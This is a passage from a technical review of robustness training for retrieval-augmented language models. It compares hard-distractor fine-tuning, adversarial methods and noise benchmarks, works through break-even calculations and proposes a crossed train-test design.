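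Their training data came from a general instruction set, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning on short factual questions. Still, it suggests supervised distractor mixing is a risky default for a model that reasons at length before it answers. For such a model, the plain baseline should also include reinforcement learning on the same noisy inputs, without an adversary to choose them.

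## Harder distractors, and the cost when the right passage is present

RAAT and ATM search for damaging passages during training. It takes less compute to measure how distracting each passage is once, before training, and then fine-tune on the most distracting ones with the ordinary loss. When Amiraz and colleagues did this, training on harder distractors usually raised the larger of their two models' accuracy on ungrounded inputs and lowered it on grounded ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the retriever misses the right passage.

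### Scoring how distracting a passage is

For a passage *p* that doesn't contain the answer to question *q*, the distracting effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The prompt contains one passage and instructions to answer only from that passage, or to reply NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. The passage's score is one minus the probability that the model starts its reply with NO-RESPONSE, so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05. Scoring takes little computation because the model never has to write an answer.

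The score measures failure to abstain, which is not quite the same as harm to the answer. A model that knows the answer may ignore the instruction to abstain and reply correctly from memory, which makes the passage look distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect every passage for a question about equally, so the ranking of passages would stay the same. The score also fails for models that follow instructions badly. Falcon-3-3B often answered whatever the passage contained, so most passages received very high scores.

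To check whether the score predicts lost accuracy, the researchers paired the gold passage with one distractor at a time, in both orders, and averaged the results. They called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. For three of the seven models, the table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with only the gold passage, and the points lost when a distractor was added.

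| Model | Gold-only accuracy | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

The seven models lost 0.5 to 5.4 points with a weak distractor and 6 to 11 with a hard one. The three 3B models each lost about 11 points with a hard distractor, so small models have the most to gain from training against hard distractors.

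Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage's distracting effect depends little on the model, but the rank correlations between pairs of models range from 0.47 to 0.76. For a question about when a car first had an airbag, a passage about airbag patents from the 1950s had a distracting effect of 0.95 with Qwen-2.5-3B and 0 with Qwen-2.5-7B. Passages that are hard for one model may therefore be easy for another.

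### Finding and writing hard distractors

Ordinary search followed by a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders the top results, was the most productive source of hard distractors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked passage without the answer was the most distracting, or tied for most distracting, on 52% of questions. Passages lower in the search ranking were steadily less distracting, and adding the reranker made those near the top more distracting. A better retriever misses the answer less often, but the distractors it returns are harder.

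One example is the question of when the anime *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005. The hard distractor is an accurate, on-topic search result about a later English dub, which began airing there on September 29, 2007. All seven models gave this distractor the maximum score, and Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the gold passage was in its context.

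Search can't always supply such a passage, especially in a small collection, so the researchers added two other sources. Their answer-skewed retriever subtracts the numerical representation of the answer from that of the question and searches with the result, which favours passages near the topic but away from the answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage:

- a passage on a closely related subject, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asks for Lincoln's own
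- a passage about a hypothetical or past situation in which the answer would be different
- a passage that gives a wrong answer and denies it
- a passage that gives a wrong answer as a conjecture

A filter discarded any passage that contained or implied the true answer. On 28% of questions, the most distracting passage from the eight methods was one of the written ones. Among the written passages, the denials and conjectures were the most distracting, probably because they contain a specific wrong answer, as counterfactual passages do.

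### The training experiment

Amiraz and colleagues took 800 questions from Natural Questions and built three training sets, each with five passages per question:

- **Retrieve** uses the top five search results.
- **Rerank** uses the top five after reranking.
- **Hard** uses the most distracting passages from all the methods. Half of its examples contain one gold passage and the four most distracting passages. The other half contain the five most distracting passages and no gold passage.

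They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for three passes over each set. Retrieve and Rerank are plain distractor mixing. Hard resembles offline adversarial augmentation, but selects passages by the abstention score instead of the loss on the true answer.

The tests cover the remaining Natural Questions and three datasets not used in training, with lists built in all three ways. Scores are subspan EM. The table compares training on Rerank with training on Hard.

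| Model and test set | Ungrounded: Rerank / Hard | Grounded: Rerank / Hard | Overall: Rerank / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Natural Questions | 19.9 / 32.0 | 63.2 / 59.8 | 47.0 / 49.4 |
| 8B, PopQA | 18.0 / 21.6 | 75.1 / 71.2 | 51.2 / 50.4 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 58.4 / 68.9 | 87.5 / 87.0 | 79.4 / 82.0 |
| 8B, WebQuestions | 30.4 / 36.8 | 59.6 / 59.7 | 48.6 / 51.0 |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 11.5 / 21.4 | 56.5 / 55.6 | 39.7 / 42.8 |
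| 3B, PopQA | 9.6 / 14.9 | 60.3 / 63.6 | 39.1 / 43.2 |
| 3B, TriviaQA | 33.3 / 54.1 | 76.7 / 82.3 | 64.7 / 74.5 |
| 3B, WebQuestions | 20.3 / 35.0 | 54.1 / 58.7 | 41.3 / 49.7 |

Hard training raised ungrounded accuracy in every row. For the 8B model, it lowered grounded accuracy by 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 3.9 on PopQA, but barely changed it on the other two datasets. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge the drop and describe it as small.

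The 3B model mostly avoided this drop in grounded accuracy, losing 0.9 points on Natural Questions and gaining 3.3 to 5.6 points on the other three datasets. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, since Rerank training left the 3B model at 64.7 on TriviaQA, below the 67.8 it scored with no fine-tuning. The gains on those three datasets are only 1.0 to 3.6 points when compared with Retrieve training, which worked slightly better for the 3B model. The headline improvement of up to 7.5% also comes from the 3B model, on WebQuestions.

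### The break-even share

A single formula shows when a gain on ungrounded inputs makes up for a loss on grounded ones. Let *s* be the share of a user's questions for which the retriever returns no gold passage. Let *g* be the points gained on ungrounded inputs and *c* the points lost on grounded ones. The change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta(s) = s\,g - (1-s)\,c$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share

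$$s^{*} = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The harder training pays off only when the retriever fails on more than this share of questions.

For the 8B model on Natural Questions, *c* is 63.2 − 59.8 = 3.4 and *g* is 32.0 − 19.9 = 12.1, so the break-even share is 3.4/15.5, or about 22%. The share is 52% on PopQA, where *c* is 3.9 and *g* is 3.6, and about 5% on TriviaQA. On WebQuestions there was no grounded loss, so Hard training does better at any share.

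Suppose a good retriever misses the answer on one question in ten. With the Natural Questions figures, Hard training would gain 0.1 × 12.1 = 1.2 points on the failures and lose 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.1 points on the successes, for a net loss of 1.9 points. With the PopQA figures, the net loss would be 3.2 points. If the retriever missed 40% of the time, Hard training would produce a net gain of 2.8 points with the Natural Questions figures, but still a net loss of 0.9 with the PopQA figures.

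The calculation treats *c* and *g* as constants, but both vary. When a retriever improves, the questions it still misses tend to be about obscure facts, which the model is also less likely to remember. Training the model to fall back on memory then helps less, so *g* shrinks and the break-even share rises.

### Results on ordinary search results

The paper's appendix breaks the results down by type of test list and shows both effects. Amiraz and colleagues describe their test set as a balanced mixture of the three types, but the pooled averages match the breakdown only if about half the lists are hard. The hard lists come from the same procedure as the Hard training set, so about half of the test has the same kind of noise that this one method was trained on.

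The next table omits the hard lists. It shows how many points the 8B model's accuracy changes when it is trained on Hard instead of Rerank, and the share of ungrounded inputs in each test.

| Test | Grounded | Ungrounded | Overall | Ungrounded share | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search results | −4.9 | +9.6 | −1.8 | 21% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, reranked | −7.7 | +4.5 | −5.1 | 22% | 63% |
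| PopQA, search results | −4.9 | +0.7 | −3.2 | 32% | 88% |
| PopQA, reranked | −6.5 | +1.2 | −4.5 | 27% | 84% |
| TriviaQA, search results | −2.9 | +11.9 | −1.8 | 7% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, reranked | −1.8 | +11.1 | −1.3 | 4% | 14% |
| WebQuestions, search results | −1.7 | +4.1 | −0.3 | 26% | 29% |
| WebQuestions, reranked | −1.0 | +3.9 | 0.0 | 21% | 20% |

On passages returned by a real retriever, Hard training did worse than plain mixing in seven of eight tests and tied in the other. It also did worse than Retrieve training in all eight. Its pooled advantage comes entirely from the hard lists, where it led Rerank training by 2.7 to 8.5 points overall.

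The losses of 5.1 and 4.5 points on reranked results are about three standard errors, given roughly 1,100 and 950 test questions, but the losses on TriviaQA and WebQuestions are small enough to be chance. The ungrounded gains on TriviaQA also come from very few questions. The percentages for reranked results are consistent with a group of 36 questions, so the 11.1-point gain would be four more correct answers.

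In three of the eight tests, the Hard-trained 8B model also had lower grounded accuracy than the untuned model. On reranked Natural Questions it scored 61.2, compared with 63.6 for the untuned model, and on the two TriviaQA tests it scored 2.7 and 1.5 points lower.

The ungrounded gain on Natural Questions was 14.2 points on hard lists, 9.6 on search results and 4.5 on reranked results. One reason the gain was largest on hard lists is that they lack a gold passage by design, whether or not the question is difficult, while the other ungrounded lists come from questions for which the retriever failed to find one. Consistent with this, the Hard-trained model scored 39.0 on ungrounded hard lists and 16.7 on ungrounded search results. Another reason is that only the Hard-trained model was trained on such difficult lists.

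Hard training compared more favourably with Rerank training for the 3B model. On search results and reranked results, it beat Rerank training by 3.4 to 5.0 points on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, roughly tied with it on PopQA, and lost by 2.6 and 4.5 points on Natural Questions. A developer with a small model and questions unlike the training data could therefore gain from harder distractors even with ordinary retrieval.

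### Hardness or the missing gold passages

Half of the Hard examples have no gold passage. In the Retrieve and Rerank sets, the gold passage is missing only when the retriever fails to find it, which happens for about 21% of the Natural Questions test and probably a similar share of the training data. The Hard-trained model was therefore trained on more than twice the share of examples that require answering from memory, which alone could raise its ungrounded accuracy.

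Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest how much this might matter. When they raised the ungrounded share from 20% to 50%, without selecting for hardness, average recall on ungrounded AmbigQA inputs rose by 4 points. The ungrounded gain from Hard training on Natural Questions was about 12 points on the pooled test. If the effect were the same size in both studies, the ungrounded share would explain about a third of that gain. But Shen's group used other models, single passages and several times as many training examples, so this is only a rough guide.

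Part of the gain seems to come from the hardness of the distractors. On hard lists that contain a gold passage, where practice at answering from memory shouldn't help a model find the answer in the text, Hard training raised the 3B model's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.1 points over Rerank training. For the 8B model, the changes were +1.9, −0.7, +3.0 and +2.6 points, an average of 1.7. Hard distractors taught the small model to pick out the right passage among very misleading ones, but the larger model, which was already better at this, learned much less. Both results come from test lists made by the training procedure.

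The number of gold passages also differs. A grounded Hard example contains exactly one, while a list of search results can contain several that support each other. A model trained only on examples with one gold passage may learn to expect one good source among four bad ones and give too little weight to passages that agree. This would explain why the 8B model lost accuracy on grounded search results but not on grounded hard lists, though nobody has tested it.

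Two more training sets, built from the same 800 questions, would separate these explanations:

| Training set | Ungrounded share | Where the distractors come from | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerank | About 21% | Reranked search results | – |
| Rerank with gold passages removed | 50% | Reranked search results | More practice without the answer |
| Random pick from all eight methods | 50% | Same sources as Hard, drawn at random | More varied distractors |
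| Hard | 50% | Same sources, most distracting only | Choosing the hardest |

A developer would build the second row by taking some of the lists, deleting every passage that contains the answer, and filling the gaps with passages from lower in the ranking. The third row is the matched mixing baseline because it differs from Hard only in passage selection. Its grounded lists should also contain one gold passage each, like the Hard lists.

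If the second row reached about 32% on the pooled ungrounded Natural Questions inputs, scoring passages would have added nothing there. If it also showed the same drop on grounded inputs, that drop would come from the missing gold passages too, and a developer could reduce it by lowering the ungrounded share. If only the last row showed the gain, hardness would explain it. The published results give one score for each combination of model and training set. Repeating all four rows with several seeds would take little compute, since each run needs only 800 examples and a LoRA update.

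### Other measurements of the cost

The grounded inputs in these tests also contain distractors, and Amiraz and colleagues didn't retest their fine-tuned models with the gold passage alone. Other results are mixed on whether robustness training has to lower accuracy on good inputs. Gold-only accuracy rose with RAAT, and Shen's group found almost no loss from ungrounded training except on multi-hop questions.

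The RbFT ablation allows a cleaner comparison because one version differs from full RbFT only in its answering examples. Tu and colleagues trained that version on defect detection and on answering from intact lists, while full RbFT learns to answer from damaged lists. On intact test lists, full RbFT scored 1.3 points lower in EM with Llama and 0.1 lower with Qwen. When every test passage was defective, it scored 6.2 and 4.5 points higher, respectively.

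The same formula applies if *s* is the share of questions for which all five passages are defective. The break-even share is 1.3/(1.3 + 6.2), or 17%, for Llama and 2% for Qwen. The Llama loss is about 1.4 standard errors on 3,000 questions, so the true loss may be zero. Both are 3B models, like the Llama model that mostly avoided the loss in the hard-distractor experiment.

*PrismRAG* fine-tunes Llama-3.1-70B on about 10,300 examples. A quarter of them pair a gold passage with an altered copy that has different names, places or dates, and the rest train the model to plan its reasoning. The average score over twelve benchmarks, measured as accuracy minus the rate of false answers, rose from 78.4 to 83.8. However, the score fell from 83 to 71 on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and from 93 to 89 on HotpotQA.

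The distractors may not have caused those losses. In the same comparison, a model fine-tuned to produce only final answers, without written reasoning, fell to 68 on FinQA and 63 on HotpotQA, so any fine-tuning on this data seems to put those skills at risk. Each benchmark also has only 100 test questions, so the 4-point drop could easily be chance, and the 12-point drop is about two standard errors.

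Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers and for copying or paraphrasing the useful information before answering. With hard distractors written for each question, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 untrained, 31.5 with the answer reward alone, and 33.4 with both rewards. The model trained with both rewards also beat the untrained one on the benchmarks without distractors, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the method has no trade-off.

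Their training set mixes four kinds of input: the question alone, the question with a helpful hint, with a distractor, and with both. If the four kinds were equally common, about a quarter of the examples had a helpful hint and no distractor. Lee and colleagues name these clean examples as one likely cause of the gain. The comparison with an untrained model can't show whether the distractors reduced the gain, because a model trained only on the inputs without distractors might have gained more.

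Counterfactual training can lower answer recall much more when the model is trained to give the false answer. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), one version of Llama-2-7B was trained on Wikipedia-based passages that agreed with its existing knowledge, and another on ones that contradicted it. Answer recall on Natural Questions was 55.8 for the first version and 47.4 for the second. On TriviaQA it was 72.1 and 59.1. The two versions were within 1.5 points of each other on four of the other nine datasets.

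The researchers checked that each altered passage supported the false answer, so the model was probably learning to follow the text even when its memory was right. RAAT and RbFT train models to do the opposite, so they may not cause similar losses. Developers who reuse a counterfactual dataset without checking which answer it sets as the target risk losses like these.

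## Tests on noise the model was not trained on

Most of the gains described so far come from test sets with the same kind of noise as the training data. On such a test, a model that has only learned to recognize how the noise was made, from signs such as a fixed position, a writing style or a small set of substituted names, can score the same as one that has learned to weigh evidence. A large gain may therefore disappear when the bad passages come from a different source.

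### The precedent in reading comprehension

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that always contain the answer. Their method, AddSent, ends each paragraph with a new sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When AddSent added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong model of the time changed its answer from John Elway, which is correct, to Jeff Dean. AddSent lowered the sixteen models' average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4.

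They then added such sentences to the training data of BiDAF, a small neural network that picks its answer out of the paragraph, and retrained it from scratch. This seemed to largely solve the problem on AddSent. They also wrote a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The table gives F1 scores.

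| Test set | Ordinary training | Training with added sentences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 35.6 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 4.9 |

Only about a seventh of the gain remained after two superficial changes to the test. Jia and Liang suggest the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

A fixed rule generated the training sentences without using the model's loss. The failure can therefore occur without a min-max objective, and plain mixing with distractors from a single source carries the same risk.

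Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model and tried a remedy. They inserted the distractor sentence at a random position and drew each fake answer at random from SQuAD answers of the same type, so that neither the position nor the fake answer predicted which sentence was the distractor. The table gives F1 for the three kinds of training.

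| Training | Original SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence at start | Random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Varied positions and answers | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The varied training lowered the score on AddSent by 2.6 points and raised scores on the other three adversarial sets by 17 to 30 points. It used more random variation and did not search for harder examples. But all four sets are versions of AddSent and alter the question in the same way, so the results don't show how the model would handle a different kind of distractor.

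Adversarial training can also raise scores on an unfamiliar test without making the model less sensitive to noise. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes BERT models trained against small worst-case changes, found using the gradient of the loss. The best of these models also scored highest on AddSent, but largely because it was better on ordinary questions. RAAT showed the same pattern on RAG-Bench, whose bad passages match its training. It was more accurate than plain mixing in every condition, but noise reduced its accuracy by about as much.

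### Random passages, longer lists and no reranking

The clearest RAG version of this experiment, in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, tests plain distractor mixing. The paper fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B on 450,000 general-knowledge questions, each with five retrieved passages. In some runs, random passages from the collection replace the lowest-ranked ones and serve as irrelevant distractors. The paper also tries two kinds of target answer, the usual short reference answers and fuller answers written by Mistral-7B.

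They then changed the test inputs in three ways. The first replaced four of the five passages with random ones, the same noise used in training. The second left out the reranker, and the third increased the number of passages from five to twenty. Their robustness score is a model's accuracy on the changed inputs divided by its accuracy on the usual five reranked passages, so 1 means no loss. These are the results on general-knowledge questions, with a language model judging whether the answers were correct.

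| Training | Four random passages | No reranker | Twenty passages | Accuracy on usual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Short answers | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Short answers, with distractors | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Mistral's answers | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Mistral's answers, with distractors | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

For both kinds of answer, training with distractors raised the score by 0.11 on the noise used in training. On the other two changes, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.04.

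The untuned model kept the largest share of its accuracy without the reranker and with twenty passages. The researchers conclude that it seems more robust than its fine-tuned versions, especially on general knowledge. The pattern was weaker on biomedical, financial and technical questions, where the untuned model kept 88% of its accuracy with four random passages, while the model trained on short answers with distractors kept 98%.

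A ratio also makes a model with low accuracy on the usual inputs look better. Multiplying each ratio by that accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy under noise. With twenty passages, the estimate is about 52% for the untuned model and 62% for the model trained on short answers. Adding distractors to that training raises the estimate from 54% to 57% when the test has four random passages, but lowers it from 60% to 58% without the reranker and from 62% to 60% with twenty passages. Accuracy on the usual inputs falls from 65% to 61%. Adding distractors therefore helps only when the test noise matches the training noise.

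Adding distractors lowered accuracy across subject areas, by 1 to 4 points in each of the five groups of datasets, whichever answers the model trained on. However, the published average for training on Mistral's answers rises from 0.58 to 0.59 with distractors, which is impossible if every group fell. The style of the target answers mattered more than the distractors. On questions that need long answers, the model scored 0.52 before any training, 0.42 after training on short answers, and 0.61 after training on Mistral's.

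The study's results may not hold for plain mixing in general, because these runs used one very small model and only irrelevant distractors, which are the easiest kind. The replacement may also have removed some gold passages from the training inputs. The study didn't include an adversarial method, so it can't show whether one would transfer better.

### Three benchmarks built apart from any one training method

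The 2025 survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found no widely used benchmark for RAG robustness, because researchers usually build their own noisy datasets. It recommends RAG-Bench for future comparisons. A shared benchmark would make scores easier to compare, but RAG-Bench would favour methods trained on passages made the same way as its own. Three newer benchmarks offer other sources of noise.

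**Magic Mushroom.** Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, built inputs for 7,468 single-hop questions from Natural Questions and 3,925 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Each input holds ten documents, and the share of bad ones can be anything from 0 to 100%. The bad documents are of four kinds:

- gold documents with a key fact swapped for a false one, which are counterfactual passages
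- poor-quality text, such as passages with altered facts or broken formatting
- neighbouring paragraphs from the gold document's Wikipedia page that don't give the answer
- text from pages that belong to another question

GPT-4 also paraphrased the gold documents, and the swapped ones had their sentence structure changed in similar ways. This is a useful precaution because a rewritten style no longer marks a document as false.

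The 0% setting is a gold-only test, and an unusually easy one because the input holds ten versions of the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 in this setting, 73.9 when half the documents were bad, and 18.0 when all of them were bad. It scored 36.8 with no documents.

The benchmark also shows that the ranking of systems can depend on the mix of noise, so a developer who tested on only one mix could choose the wrong system. Two of its scenarios each have three gold documents out of ten and differ only in the kinds of bad document. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8 in one and 75.2 in the other. Adding CRAG, which uses a small evaluator model to check the retrieved documents before the answer, raised the first score to 54.8 and lowered the second to 65.1.

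The published Magic Mushroom results cover general-purpose models and methods applied at answering time, but no generator fine-tuned to resist noise. Several of the same researchers later developed ARMOR, which trains a model to apply three of the benchmark's document labels. Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR on rebuilt versions of two multi-hop datasets and on HotpotQA, but not on Magic Mushroom.

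*RARE* has 48,322 questions drawn from company filings, economic surveys and reports on housing programmes, mostly from 2024 and 2025. (Lee and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated training reward.) The benchmark includes altered questions, such as ones with typos, and altered documents. One document test removes the answer from the gold passage, which leaves a very similar distractor. Another translates the passage into another language and back, which keeps the answer but changes the wording. A third uses the top three results from each of three retrievers. The benchmark also includes inputs with the intact gold passage, but no counterfactual passages.

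None of the nine models tested, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 families, had been fine-tuned for noise. They scored 0.55 to 0.65 when only the question changed and 0.36 to 0.51 when the document changed.

Robustness here includes handling questions that the model can't answer from memory or from the passage. The only correct reply to these is that the information is missing. Yoran and colleagues' recipe and RAAT both train a model to always answer. A model trained that way could lose points on RARE even if it ignores distractors very well, so a fair test would report the unanswerable questions separately.

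**NoisyBench.** Lee and colleagues made four versions of each problem in their eleven benchmarks, with 2,766 examples per version. One version is clean, and the others add a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is a misleading text that a language model wrote for that problem. They checked that the added text didn't help with the problem and removed the 2.7% of examples that failed. The clean version serves as a gold-only test, although many of the benchmarks, such as those for mathematics, don't involve retrieval.

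NoisyBench is the only one of the three with published results for models trained to resist noise, and its own developers trained those models. Their training set draws random documents and chats from different sources than the benchmark, but its hard negatives come from the same procedure. Lee and colleagues removed training examples that resembled test examples, which keeps test questions out of training but doesn't change how the noise is generated.

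This arrangement partly tests whether the model has fit to the generator. The table gives average scores before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and finding the useful information. The averages are harmonic means, so low scores pull them down strongly.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 44.7 | 34.8 → 40.8 | 24.6 → 33.4 |
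| Qwen3-30B | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.4 → 50.5 | 41.6 → 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 23.9 | 23.0 → 26.5 | 6.3 → 25.6 |

(The published average for Qwen3-4B on random documents after training is 55.5, but the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.7.)

The two Qwen models gained almost as much on random documents from a new source as on hard negatives from the familiar procedure, which suggests that training did not fit them closely to the generator. The DeepSeek model gained far more on hard negatives, but its average before training depends heavily on a score of 0.8 on one tool-use benchmark. The gains are measured against the models before training, so they also include anything else the training taught. No test compares an adversary with plain mixing on any of these three benchmarks.

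### A design that separates general robustness from fit

Zhu and colleagues tested ATM on passages from two other fabricating models. Because they changed only the test noise, their results may partly reflect whether the new passages were easier or harder. A crossed design avoids this problem by training on each of two kinds of noise and testing on both.

Call the two noise generators *A* and *B*. Let *S*(*A*, *B*) be the score of a model trained on noise from *A* and tested on noise from *B*, and let *S*(0, *B*) be the score on the same test of a reference model trained without noise. The general gain *G* is the average improvement on the noise that the model did not train on:

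$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(A,B)-S(0,B)+S(B,A)-S(0,A)\big]$$

The fit *F* is the average extra score that comes from training on the test's own generator:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(A,A)-S(B,A)+S(B,B)-S(A,B)\big]$$

Each subtraction compares two models on the same test set, so the set's difficulty cancels out. *G* and *F* add up to the average gain that noise-matched tests would measure.

Wang and Bansal ran an experiment like this, placing the distractor sentence either always at the end of the paragraph (*A*) or always at the start (*B*).

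| Training | Tested with sentence at end | Tested with sentence at start |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 42.45 | 41.46 |
| Sentence at end | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Sentence at start | 60.22 | 79.81 |

The matched gain averages 37.7 points. *G* is the average of 10.50 and 17.77, or 14.1 points, and *F* is the average of 19.32 and 27.85, or 23.6 points. So 63% of the reported gain would have come from fitting the position of one sentence.

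For RAG, the experiment would need these parts:

1. Two training methods, the adversarial one and its matched mixing baseline, each run once with noise from *A* and once with noise from *B*. The generators should differ in kind, for example a program that swaps names in gold passages and a language model that writes false passages from nothing. For a method like ATM, they would be two attackers built from different base models.
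2. A third source of bad passages, *C*, that nobody uses for training or for choosing settings. It could be the errors of a different retriever, or real pages that are out of date.
3. Gold passages rewritten by the same generators, in training and in testing, and a random order of passages in every input. Style and position then give no clue to which passage is false.
4. Three inputs for every test question: the gold passage alone, the gold passage with bad ones, and bad ones alone. A check should remove any supposedly bad passage that contains the true answer.
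5. At least three training runs per cell. With the reference model, that makes fifteen runs.

The difference in *G* between an adversarial method and its matched baseline is the adversary's contribution to general robustness. Suppose the adversarial method leads by 3 points on matched noise. If the two methods have the same *G*, the adversary has only improved the fit to that noise. If the lead in *G* is also 3 points and appears again on *C*, adversarial training has given the model robustness that plain mixing did not. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison, so the published results for RAAT and ATM fit either explanation.

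The fourth part matters because a model can avoid losing points on inputs without a gold passage by ignoring every document. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a test in which factual questions come with added documents that don't contain the answer. These documents lowered scores by 30 to 40%, and training on questions with irrelevant context cut the loss to 10%. This test doesn't measure whether the model still uses helpful documents, so it needs a companion test in which the documents contain the answer.

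*When History Lies* (2026) gives an example of an unmatched, paired test. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to use tools despite misleading conversation histories, then tested them, without further training, on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. Each question appeared once with only its supporting paragraphs and once with all ten paragraphs that the dataset supplies. Their best model led the next best by 3.0 points of F1 on the noisy inputs (95% interval 2.5 to 3.5). With this many paired questions, a test can detect a lead as small as the one RAAT had over plain mixing.

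Comparisons should also control for the prompt. *The Power of Noise* reported that random passages could improve answers. Mazuryk and colleagues found that the effect vanished in several newer models and attributed most of the original effect to settings used at inference. The original experiments gave chat models raw text without the chat format they were trained on. Each model in a comparison should therefore get prompts in its own format, and the ranking should hold under more than one prompt.

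### When a matched test is the right test

A developer may reply that general robustness isn't the goal. A company that answers questions from its own manuals with one retriever knows what its bad passages look like, so it should train on that retriever's mistakes and test on new questions with the same kind of mistakes. A benchmark built from Wikipedia or bank filings would test the model on errors the company's users never meet, and could lead the company to reject the better model. If learning a regular feature of the retriever's errors helps the model answer, the company benefits as long as that feature persists.

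This reply is correct, but its force depends on how much of the deployment noise matches the training noise. The break-even calculation for harder distractors also applies here if the share of matching inputs replaces the share of failed retrievals. In the multi-domain study, distractor training with short answers raised scores by roughly 3.4 points when four of the five passages were random and lowered them by 4 points on the usual inputs. If users' inputs were all of these two kinds, the training would improve the average score only if more than about 54% of them had four random passages, a share that few working retrievers reach.

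The reply is more convincing for retrieved distractors than for counterfactual passages. A developer can collect retrieved distractors by running the retriever and reading the results. False passages in real collections come from outdated pages, mistakes and people who want to mislead, and swapping one name in a gold passage imitates only some of them. Someone who plants false text can also change the attack after a defence appears, as Jia and Liang did when they moved their sentence to the start of the paragraph.

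Even a developer who knows the noise well has reason to keep a second test set with noise the model was not trained on. A new retriever, a larger collection or a longer list of passages changes the retrieval errors in the model's input, and in the multi-domain study, distractor training gave almost no protection against such changes. The matched test still needs a plain mixing baseline trained on the same noise, since a model trained that way can also learn the regular features of a known retriever's errors.
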